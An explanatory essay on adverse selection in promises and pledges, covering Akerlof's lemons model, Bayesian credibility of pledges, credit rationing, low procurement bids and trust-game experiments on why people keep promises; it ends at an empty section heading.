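# Adverse selection in commitments: when promises and pledges can be believed

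## Promises, hidden motives and the meaning of credibility

Adverse selection, a concept from the economics of information, occurs when one side of a deal knows something the other cannot see, and this hidden knowledge brings forward the worst goods or risks. Insurers have used the phrase since the 1870s, because the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to claim on it. Promises can have a similar problem. Anyone can say they will repay a loan or test a product before selling it, and those who say so most readily may mean it least. A listener who cannot tell which promises are honest must then either rely on the wrong people or give up the benefit of the honest promises too.

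The problem is most serious where people have to act on promises that no court will enforce, such as industry codes of conduct, many treaty obligations and the safety policies that artificial intelligence (AI) developers publish.

### Promises, pledges and threats

A promise is a statement by a person, company or government that it will do something it may later prefer not to do. If a baker would lose money by staying shut, an announcement that the shop will open tomorrow is a forecast rather than a promise, and nobody needs to worry about it. A pledge is a public promise, usually one that no court enforces.

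In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives a classic account of why promises are hard to make, starting from an oddity of company law. Textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since the other side would have no recourse if it defaulted. Being open to lawsuits therefore helps the company do business, even though it looks like a burden once a dispute has begun.

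The reasoning applies to any deal that leaves one side an incentive to cheat. Suppose a buyer must pay $100 in advance for goods that cost the seller $80 to supply. The seller gains $20 if it delivers and $100 if it keeps the money and sends nothing. The buyer can foresee this and does not pay, so both lose a deal that would have benefited them. Now suppose that, before any money moves, the seller accepts a penalty of $90 for failing to deliver. Cheating would then gain it only $10, so it does better by delivering, and the buyer can safely pay. The seller has made itself better off by worsening one of its own options, and it never pays the penalty. An arrangement that removes or penalises a party's later options is called a commitment device. People also use these devices on themselves, and one of Schelling's examples is taking a holiday deep in the wilderness without cigarettes.

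People often have no way to make a promise binding. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would swear never to inform on him. Both want the promise to be believable, but once free, the prisoner would have every reason to talk. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then keep him silent by threatening to reveal it.

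A threat works by the same logic in the other direction. The threatener says it will respond to the other party's misbehavior by doing something that it would, at that point, rather not do, such as calling a ruinous strike. Where the party would want to carry out the act anyway, as when a householder says he will call the police on a trespasser, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, because the other side gives way, but a successful promise does. The promiser is therefore tempted to back out just when the listener has already acted on the promise.

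Some people make pledges mainly to influence themselves. Hoffman's blog post *Bindings and assurances* discusses the public pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members undertake to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A pledger may want to bind their future self, or to become the sort of person who gives. Hoffman argues that the pledge is also a report about the pledger's likely conduct, that the pledger stakes some reputation on its accuracy, and that other people plan around it. Giving What We Can, for example, counts its pledgers when it measures its impact. He would reserve serious pledges for things one would very probably do anyway, or for cases, such as marriage, where the pledge brings something much more valuable in return. He accepts that many people do not use words this way, so a listener cannot tell from the wording alone which sort of pledge is being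 made.

### Why promises fail

A farmer who borrows money and promises to repay it after the harvest may have planned from the start to take the money and leave the district. The lender's problem is then that it doesn't know the farmer's type. A party's type is what it privately knows about itself that affects whether it will keep its word, which can include its intentions, hidden debts or a weakness for gambling.

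Alternatively, the farmer may have been sincere, but once he has the money and the lender is a day's ride away, he would rather spend it on a wedding than on seed. This is moral hazard, the temptation to break a promise once others have relied on it and cannot see what the person who made it does. A related problem, time inconsistency, arises even when the lender can see everything. Before the loan, the farmer's best plan was to borrow and repay, because the lender would not lend without expecting repayment. After the loan, his best plan is to keep the money, even though he himself has not changed.

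Or hail flattens the crop, and he cannot pay however much he wants to.

The lender loses the same sum in each case, but the remedies differ. Inquiries about the farmer's past help the lender avoid a swindler, but don't protect against hail. Collateral deals with temptation and may also deter a swindler, but it punishes the unlucky farmer along with the dishonest one. Borrowers who default for any reason will also want to blame the weather, which makes the problem worse. Schelling points out that it is often impossible to observe directly whether a promise has been kept, as when a government undertakes to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The parties may then have to tie the bargain to something they can see. A politician who buys votes under a secret ballot cannot check how anyone voted, so he may have to agree to pay only if he wins the election, which depends partly on luck.

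### Akerlof's market for lemons

The best-known model of adverse selection is in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its main example. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. A buyer cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's numerical example, with his units converted to dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, and every value in that range is equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, a car worth $1,000 to its owner would sell for between $1,000 and $1,500, and both sides would gain.

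Now let the buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer:

- At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and so $1,500 to a buyer. No buyer will pay $2,000.
- At $1,500, owners whose cars are worth more than that withdraw them, which removes the best quarter of the stock. The average remaining car is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer. No buyer will pay $1,500.
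- At $1,125, more owners withdraw, and the average car is worth about $844 to a buyer.

This does not stop at any price, because at any price *p* up to $2,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and only 3*p*/4 to buyers. No cars are sold, even though every car that is worth anything is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If buyers have enough money to buy every car, the lost gains from trade average $500 a car.

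The market would not collapse completely if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, because the average car would then be worth its price even with every lemon on the market. Akerlof says he chose the example for clarity, not realism. His evidence from actual markets is suggestive at best. He cites a 1956 American survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 percent of those over 65, and he argues that rising premiums drive away all but the least healthy older people. But he also notes that most medical insurance at the time was group insurance, which generally required people to be healthy enough to hold a job, so retirement alone could explain part of the drop.

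In the case of promises, the promiser is the seller, the promise takes the place of the car, and its hidden quality is the chance that it will be kept. The price is whatever the listener gives in return, such as a loan, a matching promise or a regulator's decision to leave an industry alone. The owner of a good car gives up something valuable when he sells, so he withdraws when the price falls. A party that means to keep its promise also gives up something valuable, because it has to do what it said, while a party that means to break it gives up very little. If listeners become sceptical and offer less in return, the sincere party may therefore be the first to stop promising. The comparison is imperfect because a car's quality is fixed before the sale, while a promise's quality depends partly on what the promiser does afterwards. Promises therefore involve moral hazard as well as adverse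 selection.

One of Akerlof's cases is a market in promises, since a loan is money in exchange for a promise to repay. Village moneylenders in India charged 15, 25 and even 50 percent interest while the prime rates of large city banks were between 6 and 10 percent. Akerlof argues that a middleman who borrowed from a bank to undercut the moneylender would have attracted the borrowers who do not repay. The moneylender could lend because he could easily enforce his contracts or because he knew his borrowers' characters. A mill manager told Akerlof that Iranian cotton-ginning companies, which lent to growers, similarly expected heavy losses in their first years, before they knew the local people. These are anecdotes, and a moneylender with no local competitors might have charged high rates in any case. Still, they illustrate Akerlof's view that dishonesty does more harm by preventing honest business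 than through the money that cheats take.

### Credibility as a probability

It is more useful to treat credibility as a probability than as something a promise either has or lacks. A promise's credibility is how likely a well-informed listener should think it that the promiser will keep it. How much credibility is enough depends on what is at stake. A credibility of 60 percent may be enough when a friend promises to bring the wine, but it may be far too low when a manufacturer promises that it has checked the brakes.

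To work out the number, the listener needs to know who makes such promises. In an invented example, each of 100 companies may sign a pledge to report every serious accident. Sixty are reliable, each with a 90 percent chance of reporting as pledged, and the other 40 are unreliable, each with a 20 percent chance. For simplicity, assume that signing changes nobody's behaviour. The listener knows these figures but cannot tell which companies are reliable. The chance that a company picked at random would report properly is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 percent.

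Then a company signs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that it is reliable:

P(reliable, given that it signed) = (share reliable × signing rate of the reliable) ÷ (share of all companies that sign)

Suppose that half of the reliable companies sign and the rest are put off by the cost of doing what the pledge requires, while 90 percent of the unreliable ones sign because they expect no such cost. Out of 100 companies, 30 reliable and 36 unreliable ones then sign. The chance that a signatory is reliable is 30/66, or 45 percent, down from the listener's initial 60 percent. The credibility of its pledge is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2, or about 52 percent. Hearing the promise should therefore lower the listener's trust in the company.

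| Who signs | Signatories | Reliable share of signatories | Credibility of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of reliable, 90% of unreliable | 66 | 45% | 52% |
| 50% of reliable, 50% of unreliable | 50 | 60% | 62% |
| 90% of reliable, 30% of unreliable | 66 | 82% | 77% |

The top row shows adverse selection in promises, where those who choose to promise are less reliable than the population they come from. The bottom row shows the opposite, advantageous selection. Both rows have 66 signatories, so counting signatories cannot distinguish them. In the top row, refusing to sign is a sign of reliability, since 30 of the 34 companies that refused are reliable.

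In the middle row both types sign equally often, so the listener learns nothing from a pledge. The listener starts with odds of 60 to 40 that a company is reliable, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two signing rates. When the rates are equal the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change, however solemn the wording of the pledge. In practice the listener has to guess the signing rates, and two sensible people can disagree about a pledge simply because their guesses differ.

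Game theorists call it pooling when reliable and unreliable parties make the same promise, and separating when only the reliable ones make it. With separating, others can tell who is reliable from the promise alone.

Cheap talk is communication that neither burdens nor binds the speaker. It does not always end in pooling, where reliable and unreliable parties say the same thing, even though both can say the words equally easily. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticise economists for inconsistency, sometimes assuming that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and sometimes that nobody should ever believe it. They think both views are wrong. Words are enough in an example from Schelling: two people who have argued about where to meet for dinner and settled on a restaurant will both go there, because neither gains by going elsewhere. The promises discussed here are different,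 because the promiser may later gain by breaking them. For such cases, Schelling puts more weight on moves than on speech, because a move can carry a visible burden or risk, or close off later choices. Theories of costly signalling concern which of those burdens an unreliable party would refuse to take on.

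## How selection can make the people who promise less reliable

In the accident-reporting example, the cost of keeping the pledge put off half of the reliable companies, while most of the unreliable ones signed. The argument behind that example has three premises:

1. Parties that mean to keep a promise count the cost of keeping it before they make it.
2. Parties that do not mean to keep it have no such cost to count, and without a penalty they lose nothing by breaking it.
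3. Listeners cannot tell the two apart, so both receive the same trust.

If all three hold, reliable parties drop out as a promise becomes more demanding, while unreliable ones stay. Suppose timber importers pledge to buy no illegally logged wood. An importer that intends to keep the pledge has to trace its supplies and give up some cheap ones, and it will weigh that against the customers it hopes to win. An insincere importer only has to print the logo. If the organisers then require members to trace every log to the stump, the sincere importer may leave, but the insincere one has no reason to.

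### A model of who promises

In this invented example, 80 out of 100 parties are reliable, which means that they keep the promise if they make it. Their costs of keeping it are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum, *C*, which is higher for a more demanding promise. The other 20 parties never keep the promise and face no penalty for breaking it.

Every party that promises gains trust worth 10*r*, where the keep rate *r* is the share of promisers who keep their word. That trust is worth 10 if they all do and 5 if half do. Everyone knows these figures, but listeners cannot tell which promisers are reliable.

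A reliable party promises only if 10*r* covers its cost. Because costs range evenly up to *C*, the share of reliable parties that promise is 10*r*/*C*. All the unreliable parties promise, since they gain something and lose nothing. Writing *p* for the reliable share of the population (0.8) and *b* for the value of complete trust (10), the keep rate is the number of reliable promisers divided by the number of all promisers:

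*r* = (*pbr*/*C*) ÷ (*pbr*/*C* + 1 − *p*)

Dividing both sides by *r* and rearranging gives:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pb*)

With these numbers, *r* = 1 − *C*/40 when *C* is at least 8. When *C* is below 8, trust is worth enough to cover even the highest cost, so all 100 parties promise and the keep rate is 0.8.

| Maximum cost *C* | Keep rate | Reliable promisers | Unreliable promisers | Refusers (all reliable) |
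|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 7 | 20 | 73 |
| 40 or more | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

A stricter pledge therefore ends up with a worse group of signatories. When *C* doubles from 10 to 20, the number of kept promises falls from 60 to 20, so each one would have to do three times as much good to make up for the loss. The decline comes entirely from which parties leave, since none of those that stay has become less honest.

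The reliable promisers withdraw in stages. At *C* = 10, trust is worth 7.5. When costs double, the promise costs 30 of the 60 reliable promisers more than that, so they withdraw. That leaves 30 reliable promisers and 20 unreliable ones, so the keep rate drops to 60 percent and trust is worth only 6. Reliable promisers with costs between 6 and 7.5 then withdraw, which lowers the keep rate again, and the process continues until the rate settles at 50 percent.

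Everyone who refuses to promise in this model is reliable, because the unreliable parties always accept. At *C* = 20, a listener who took refusal as a sign of bad faith would be wrong about all 60 refusers. But trusting refusers instead wouldn't work, because the unreliable parties would then refuse too. An honest refuser also may not do what the pledge asks. An importer may decline the timber pledge because it intends to keep buying the cheap wood and does not want to lie about it.

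At *C* = 40, trust collapses wherever it starts. Suppose listeners gave promisers a credibility of 10 percent. Trust would be worth 1, which would cover the costs of one reliable party in 40, or two of the 80. Only two of the 22 promisers would then be honest, a keep rate of 9 percent, which is lower than listeners assumed. At 9 percent credibility, fewer than two reliable parties would promise, and the keep rate would fall again. If listeners instead begin by trusting promisers as much as the general population, at 80 percent, the keep rate falls to 44 percent, then 31, 24 and 19, and keeps falling toward zero.

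This is a loss, because a quarter of the reliable parties have costs below 10 even at *C* = 40. Those 20 parties would gain from promising if people believed them, just as Akerlof's owners of good cars would gain from selling if buyers could recognise a good car.

The listeners' caution is part of the problem. Suppose they gave every promiser the full 10, as a regulator might by exempting all signatories from inspection. At *C* = 40, the 20 reliable parties with costs below 10 would then promise alongside the 20 unreliable ones, and half of the promises would be kept instead of none. However, the listeners would be rewarding every promise as if it were certain to be kept.

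### Borrowers who accept high interest rates

A bank may refuse a borrower who offers to pay 30 percent interest instead of 20, even though the borrower is making a larger promise. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) explains why.

In an invented example, 100 people each want to borrow $100 and have no collateral. Eighty have safe projects that will return $120. The other 20 have gambles with a 60 percent chance of returning $160 and a 40 percent chance of returning nothing. At 19 percent interest everyone applies, and the bank gets back an average of about $109 per loan. At 21 percent the safe borrowers leave, because they would owe more than their projects earn. The gamblers stay, since they have a 60 percent chance of keeping $39 and lose nothing if they fail. The bank now gets back an average of less than $73 per loan. It would still lose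 money at higher rates, because even at 60 percent interest, the most a successful gambler could pay, it would get back an average of only $96 per loan.

In Stiglitz and Weiss's basic model, all the projects have the same average return and differ only in risk. The safer borrowers still leave first, because a borrower keeps whatever the project earns above the agreed repayment but can lose no more than the collateral. The bank never receives more than the agreed repayment, and it bears much of the loss if the project fails. A riskier project is therefore better for the borrower and worse for the bank. Each time a group of safer borrowers drops out, the bank's average return on its loans falls.

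The result can be credit rationing. The bank keeps its interest rate at the level that earns it the most and turns some applicants away, even though they look identical to those it accepts and would pay a higher rate. Normally a shortage pushes the price up until supply meets demand. The bank doesn't raise its rate because an offer to pay more is a reason to doubt that the borrower will repay.

Risky borrowers need not be dishonest, since they repay when their projects succeed. Their hidden type is how likely they are to be able to keep the promise. Stiglitz and Weiss also find a separate incentive effect, in which a higher interest rate leads the same borrower to choose a riskier project. Asking for more collateral raises the bank's return from any given borrower, but it can worsen the mix of borrowers, because the wealthier people who can provide it may also be more willing to gamble. Stiglitz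 and Weiss claim only that rationing can happen under reasonable assumptions.

Other assumptions reverse the order in which borrowers leave. Suppose every project earns the same amount if it succeeds, and borrowers differ only in their chance of success. The borrower with the worst chance then gains least from a loan and is the first to leave when rates rise. *Too much investment* (de Meza and Webb, 1987) shows that hidden information can lead to too much lending rather than too little, and that a rate above the free-market level would then correct it. The form of the contract also matters. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets* (Stiglitz, 1995) acknowledges later work in which the rationing of the 1981 model disappears if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing. A shareholder, unlike a lender, gets part of the winnings from a successful gamble.

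Some lenders have tested the idea by sending out different offers at random. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu (2010), in *The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market*, found that people who responded to a large lender's worse card offers had poorer credit records. They were also significantly more likely to default later, even after the researchers allowed for observable risk, demographic characteristics and economic shocks. *Credit Solicitations as Market Experiments in the U.S. Credit Card Industry*, a Kellogg School of Management teaching case based on research by Larry Ausubel, also reports that people who had responded to higher rates fell behind on payments and went bankrupt more often over 27 months.

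The poorer credit records are good evidence of selection, because they date from before anyone accepted a card. The later defaults are harder to interpret. People who accept a high rate usually have to pay it, and the extra interest may itself cause them to default.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two explanations by working with a South African lender that typically charged about 200 percent annual interest. The lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen rates to about 58,000 former clients. After approving the loans, it told some clients that they would pay a lower rate than their letter had offered. Some people who had accepted a high rate therefore paid the same low rate as people who had accepted a low one. Any difference in repayment between the two groups had to come from the kind of people who accepted each offer, or from how hard they had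 expected to work at repaying.

The estimates pointed towards adverse selection in all eight versions of the analysis, but none was statistically significant. On one measure, an extra percentage point on the monthly interest rate in the letter was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the share of debt that was overdue, which averaged 9 percent. The evidence for moral hazard was much stronger. The lender surprised some borrowers with an offer of cheaper future loans if they repaid, and this reduced default by an estimated 13 to 21 percent.

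This is only weak evidence against adverse selection among strangers. Everyone in the experiment had borrowed from the lender before and had a good repayment history, so it already excluded many of the worst risks. Karlan and Zinman expect adverse selection to be greater among new clients.

### Contractors who bid too low

When a government awards a contract to the lowest bidder, each bid is a promise to do the work at that price. A very low bid may come from an efficient firm or from one that has little to lose by breaking its promise.

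Suppose a bridge will cost either $80 million or $120 million to build, with equal probability, and the contractor finds out only after winning the contract. A firm with plenty of money will have to pay any overrun, so it needs a price of at least $100 million to break even on average. A firm with only $5 million left can bid $90 million. If the cost turns out low, it makes $10 million. If the cost turns out high, it goes bankrupt, loses its $5 million and leaves the bridge unfinished. On average it gains $2.5 million, and it would still break even with a bid of $85 million. The weaker firm wins, and the buyer has a 50 percent chance of an unfinished bridge.

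Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003) model this problem in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*. Because bankruptcy limits their losses, firms in financial trouble bid lower than healthy ones, so the winner is likely to be a firm with a high risk of failure. Ganuza and Gomez (2014) extend the reasoning to projects that could injure outsiders. A firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so firms with little money have less to lose from an accident and can bid lower. Competition then selects contractors who are less able to compensate the people they harm.

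The results are theoretical, but some public buyers have taken the danger seriously. A 2004 European Union directive let an abnormally low bid win only after the buyer had examined the bidder's reliability. For several years Italy went further and required buyers to choose a bid close to the average instead of the lowest.

In the contract case, unlike the timber pledge, the struggling builder may fully intend to finish the bridge if costs stay low. It can offer a lower price than its rivals because someone else will bear the loss if costs rise.

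### When reliable parties do not leave first

The argument weakens if some reliable parties face no cost. A company that already traces all its timber, for example, gives up nothing by pledging to do so. Suppose 10 of the model's 80 reliable parties are in this position. At *C* = 40, they promise however little trust they get in return. This makes the pledge credible enough to attract about eight other reliable parties, and the keep rate settles at 48 percent instead of zero. The pledge therefore collapses completely only if almost nobody would do what it promises anyway. However, the 48 percent overstates what the pledge achieves, because those 10 parties would have acted the same way without it.

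The second premise, that a party loses nothing by breaking a promise, often fails too. Even where no court will enforce a promise, a party that breaks it may lose customers or feel ashamed, and organisers can add penalties. These consequences can change who leaves first. In Karlan and Zinman's theoretical model, a higher interest rate draws in riskier borrowers only if an unsuccessful borrower is better off defaulting than repaying. If defaulting is worse than repaying, riskier borrowers have more to lose by borrowing and are the first to give up the loan as the rate rises, so selection becomes advantageous.

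Delaying the reward until the promiser has performed can have a similar effect without any penalty. If a buyer pays for goods on delivery, a cheat gains nothing by promising to send them. But many promises cannot work this way. A borrower needs the money before the harvest, and a regulator that leaves an industry alone in return for a safety pledge may not find out for years whether the companies kept it.

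Listeners also usually know more than the third premise supposes. Suppose they could identify 10 of the 20 unreliable parties and ignore them. At *C* = 20, the keep rate would rise from 50 to 75 percent. Trust would then be worth 7.5 instead of 5, so the number of reliable promisers would rise from 20 to 30, with one honest party that had stayed away joining for each cheat excluded. Checking people's records can help even when it catches only some of the cheats. Checking also makes selection harder to detect in a market such as lending, because the lender has already turned away the applicants it can recognise as bad risks.

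On the other hand, unreliable parties may want trust more than reliable ones do. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that firms may join an industry code to mask poor environmental performance if nothing screens them out. A stronger desire for trust would make no difference in the model, because all the unreliable parties already promise. But where joining has a drawback, such as a membership fee, that desire would help explain why they still join.

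Finally, selection happens only when parties can choose whether to promise. If a law or a trade association requires every party to make the promise, the promisers are the whole population, and in the model 80 percent of them keep their word. That figure assumes that reliable parties would keep a promise they were forced to make, however burdensome it was. Some would probably feel less bound by it than by one they had chosen to make.

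### Sincere promisers who misjudge the cost

The 20 unreliable parties in the model could be managers who sincerely believe the promise will cost them nothing, rather than cheats, and who abandon it when the bills arrive. They would promise as readily as cheats and break their promises as often, so every number in the table would stay the same. A pledge can therefore attract an unreliable group of signatories even if all of them intend to keep it.

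Honest mistakes can make the people who promise less reliable, even when estimates of the cost are correct on average, because those who underestimate the cost are more likely to promise. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to each of two firms, and that keeping the promise would actually cost each of them 6. One firm estimates the cost at 4 and the other at 8, so their average estimate is correct. Only the first firm promises, because it wrongly believes that keeping the promise would cost less than the trust is worth.

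Competition makes this worse. If ten equally capable builders estimate the cost of the same bridge and bid accordingly, the contract goes to the one whose estimate was lowest. Economists call this the winner's curse, because winning is evidence that the winner's estimate was too low. A careful builder allows for this by bidding higher than its estimate suggests, and so wins less often.

Overconfident promisers can be harder to screen out than cheats, because they answer questions about their intentions honestly and reassuringly. Penalties deter them less, since they do not expect to incur them, although a penalty may make them try harder once they see how much the promise requires. Better information about how much keeping the promise will require is more likely to help. Before accepting a promise, a listener can ask how much similar promises have required of other people and how accurate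 the promiser's earlier estimates were. A short trial can also help, since an overconfident promiser will discover some of what is required while it is still easy to withdraw.

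## When people who promise are more reliable: evidence from experiments

In the basic model, unreliable parties always promise because they lose nothing by breaking their word. But many people mind breaking their word, even to a stranger they will never meet. Someone who minds enough, and who expects to be tempted, may prefer not to promise. Selection can then be advantageous, meaning that people who promise are more reliable than those who don't.

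Economists have run experiments, played for real money, to test whether people who promise are more reliable. Promisers may behave well for two reasons. The screening effect is due to who chooses to promise, and the constraining effect is due to the promise itself. A lender who only wants to know whether to trust a borrower can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to ask people for promises. If promises only screen, asking for them will show who is going to cooperate without making anyone more cooperative.

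### The trust game

Many of these experiments use a game that the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg introduced in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Two strangers, A and B, never learn each other's identity. If A chooses "Out", each gets $5. If A chooses "In", the outcome depends on B:

- If B chooses "Don't Roll", B gets $14 and A gets nothing.
- If B chooses "Roll", B gets $10 and rolls a die. A gets nothing if it lands on one and $12 otherwise, which is $10 on average.

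Rolling the die costs B $4. If A ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B cheated or the roll was unlucky. If A cares only about the average payoff, "In" is worth choosing when B is more than 50 percent likely to roll.

*Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) reports the 2006 results alongside some new ones. When the players could not communicate, 20 of 45 B's rolled (44 percent). When B could first write A a note, 28 of 42 rolled (67 percent). Twenty-four of those 42 promised in the note to roll, and 18 of the 24 did (75 percent). Of the 18 who made no promise, 10 rolled (56 percent). All but two of the A's who received a promise chose "In".

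The promisers were therefore more reliable than B's as a whole, but screening alone cannot easily explain the results. If the notes had only revealed who was going to roll anyway, the overall rate of rolling should have stayed near 44 percent. Instead it rose to 67 percent, and even the B's who promised nothing rolled somewhat more often than those who could not send notes.

### Guilt, lying and selection

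Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is guilt aversion, a dislike of disappointing other people's expectations. In their formula, a B who cheats feels guilt worth *g* × 10 × *t* dollars, where *g* is B's sensitivity to guilt, 10 is A's average payoff from a roll, and *t* is the probability that B thinks A assigns to a roll. B rolls if this guilt would exceed the $4 B gains by cheating.

If B's *g* is 0.6 and B thinks A expects a roll with 45 percent probability, the guilt from cheating comes to $2.70 and B cheats. At 73 percent it comes to $4.38 and B rolls. Charness and Dufwenberg asked the B's who could write notes to guess A's expectations, and the average guess was about 45 percent among those who cheated and 73 percent among those who rolled. A promise can raise A's expectations, and B feels guiltier about cheating when B knows this. However, B's who have already decided to roll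 may assume that A expects it, in which case their choice shapes their guess.

A simpler theory, lying aversion, is that people dislike breaking their word, and that this dislike is equally strong whatever the other person expected. Under this theory, B keeps the promise if B would give up more than $4 to avoid breaking it.

Selection could produce a similar pattern even if neither kind of discomfort changes what promisers do. People who already plan to roll willingly promise to, while some of those who plan to cheat stay silent. The silent cheats give up an advantage, since a promise makes A more likely to choose "In". Some may not think of promising, but others probably stay silent because they dislike lying, so advantageous selection may itself depend on conscience.

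*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008) separates guilt from lying. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged messages before they knew which of them would face B's choice, and about 80 percent promised to roll. The computer then picked a decider in each pair and gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders could read their new partner's earlier conversation and see whether someone else had promised to roll. The partners did not know about the switch, so their expectations were as high as those of partners who had not been switched.

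Deciders who had promised rolled 73 percent of the time with their original partner, but only 54 percent of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Their guesses about what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two cases, so if guilt at disappointing people were the whole explanation, they should have rolled about equally often in both. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word for its own sake.

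His data also bear on selection. After a switch of partners, deciders rolled in 54 percent of cases whether or not they had promised. If kinder people were more likely to promise, the promisers should have treated their new partners better than the non-promisers did. Almost all of the promisers' better behaviour towards their original partners therefore seems to come from the promise constraining them. However, the test would miss people who are scrupulous only about their own promises, and promising could not distinguish people very well when four in five did it.

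The guilt theory still has some support. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) cites Vanberg's experiment as causal evidence for the theory that people want to keep their word, and a 2017 experiment by Ederer and Stremitzer as causal evidence for guilt. It describes the overall picture as incomplete.

### Promises that never arrived

In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) ran the trust game with 108 pairs at Tilburg University. Every B could write a note, but the experimenters replaced a random half of the notes with blank sheets. Before deciding whether to roll, each B learned whether the note had been delivered, so a B whose promise was blocked knew it could not have raised A's hopes.

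| | B's who promised | B's who did not |
|---|---|---|
| A received the note | 20 of 34 rolled (59%) | 9 of 20 rolled (45%) |
| A received a blank sheet | 14 of 36 rolled (39%) | 2 of 18 rolled (11%) |

Promisers rolled more often than non-promisers in both rows, and the gap was larger when A had never seen the promise. Among B's whose notes were not delivered, those who had promised and those who had not made the same average guess about A's expectations, so guilt at disappointing A does not explain why the promisers rolled more often.

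Ismayilov and Potters at first attributed the greater reliability of people who promise to the promise itself. They argued that selection could not work unless people minded breaking a promise. A few B's seemed to have promised nothing even though they were willing to roll only if their note arrived. If these B's didn't mind breaking an undelivered promise, they would have done better to promise, because A would then have been more likely to choose "In" whenever the note arrived. The argument assumes that people plan carefully, and it rests on the difference between nine people in one group and two in another.

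Ismayilov and Potters then ran a control treatment in which B's could communicate with A but could not promise. If promises caused cooperation, removing them should have lowered the average cooperation rate, but it did not. They therefore reversed their conclusion in the published version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015). They now concluded that cooperators are more likely to send promises, but that the promises do not make anyone cooperate.

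Across both rows, 49 percent of promisers rolled, compared with 29 percent of the others. On this reading, the whole gap is a screening effect. Contact did seem to change behaviour. B's rolled 54 percent of the time when A received their note and 30 percent when A did not, and the difference appeared even among B's who had written nothing. The experiment found no drop in rolling in the control treatment, where B's could not promise, but that is weaker evidence than a precise estimate of zero would be. Those B's may also have felt bound by whatever friendly message they sent instead.

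Selection was mildly advantageous. Among B's whose notes arrived, 69 percent of those who rolled had promised, compared with 56 percent of those who cheated. By Bayes' rule, a promise should raise A's estimate of the chance of a roll only from 54 to 59 percent. The notes were still useful, because one without a promise lowered the chance to 45 percent, too low for "In" to pay. The A's chose "In" more often after promises (76 percent) than after other notes (55 percent).

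It is not clear why Vanberg found a constraining effect while Ismayilov and Potters found screening. One possibility is that Vanberg's students exchanged promises before either knew who would be tempted to cheat, which is close to making an agreement. The B's in Tilburg made one-sided offers, already knowing they would be the ones with a reason to cheat.

### Ready-made and requested promises

In their 2008 experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg took away B's freedom to choose the words. Each B could send either a sheet that read "I promise to choose Roll" or a blank one. Promising became more common and less convincing:

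| | B's own words | Ready-made sheet |
|---|---|---|
| B's who promised | 24 of 42 (57%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Promisers who rolled | 18 of 24 (75%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| A's who chose "In" after a promise | 22 of 24 (92%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |

The A's trusted the ready-made promise about as much as A's in the original game had trusted a B who could not communicate. The share of promises kept fell from 75 to 61 percent, but the fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people distrust ready-made promises than that people break them more often. The instructions for the ready-made version also stated that the promise was not binding, which may have made some A's less trusting.

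One explanation is selection. B's who write their own messages have to think of promising and make the promise persuasive, and some who plan to cheat may not bother or may feel uncomfortable doing it. Handing over a printed sheet takes no thought, so most B's who plan to cheat do it, and the result is close to pooling. Charness and Dufwenberg prefer an explanation based on guilt, in which a bare promise doesn't raise A's expectations and so doesn't make cheating feel worse.

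Asking for a promise has a similar effect on who makes one. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) let A request a promise before B wrote anything. Most A's asked, and almost every B who was asked promised. A's were more likely to believe these promises than voluntary ones, but B's were no more likely to keep them.

A promise that everyone makes may still change what they do. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) tested this online with 3,003 Americans in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*. Five players took turns deciding whether to end the game for a private gain or pass it on. If all five passed, each earned 30 points, but the last player could take 50 and leave the others with 5 each. In some versions, players could tell the person before them what they intended to do.

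Cooperation rose substantially when every player had to promise either to pass or to take. When promising was optional, many players stayed silent and cooperation was not significantly higher than with no messages. Charging 5 points to send a promise made promises even rarer, and cooperation remained close to the no-message level. Casal and colleagues report that the link between promising to pass and then passing was similar under all three rules, so compulsory promising worked mainly by producing more promises. Their discussion paper may not have gone through peer review. If the result holds, an organiser may have to choose between optional promises, which can reveal more about people, and compulsory ones, which may do more to change their behaviour.

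### Charity pledges and a partner's record

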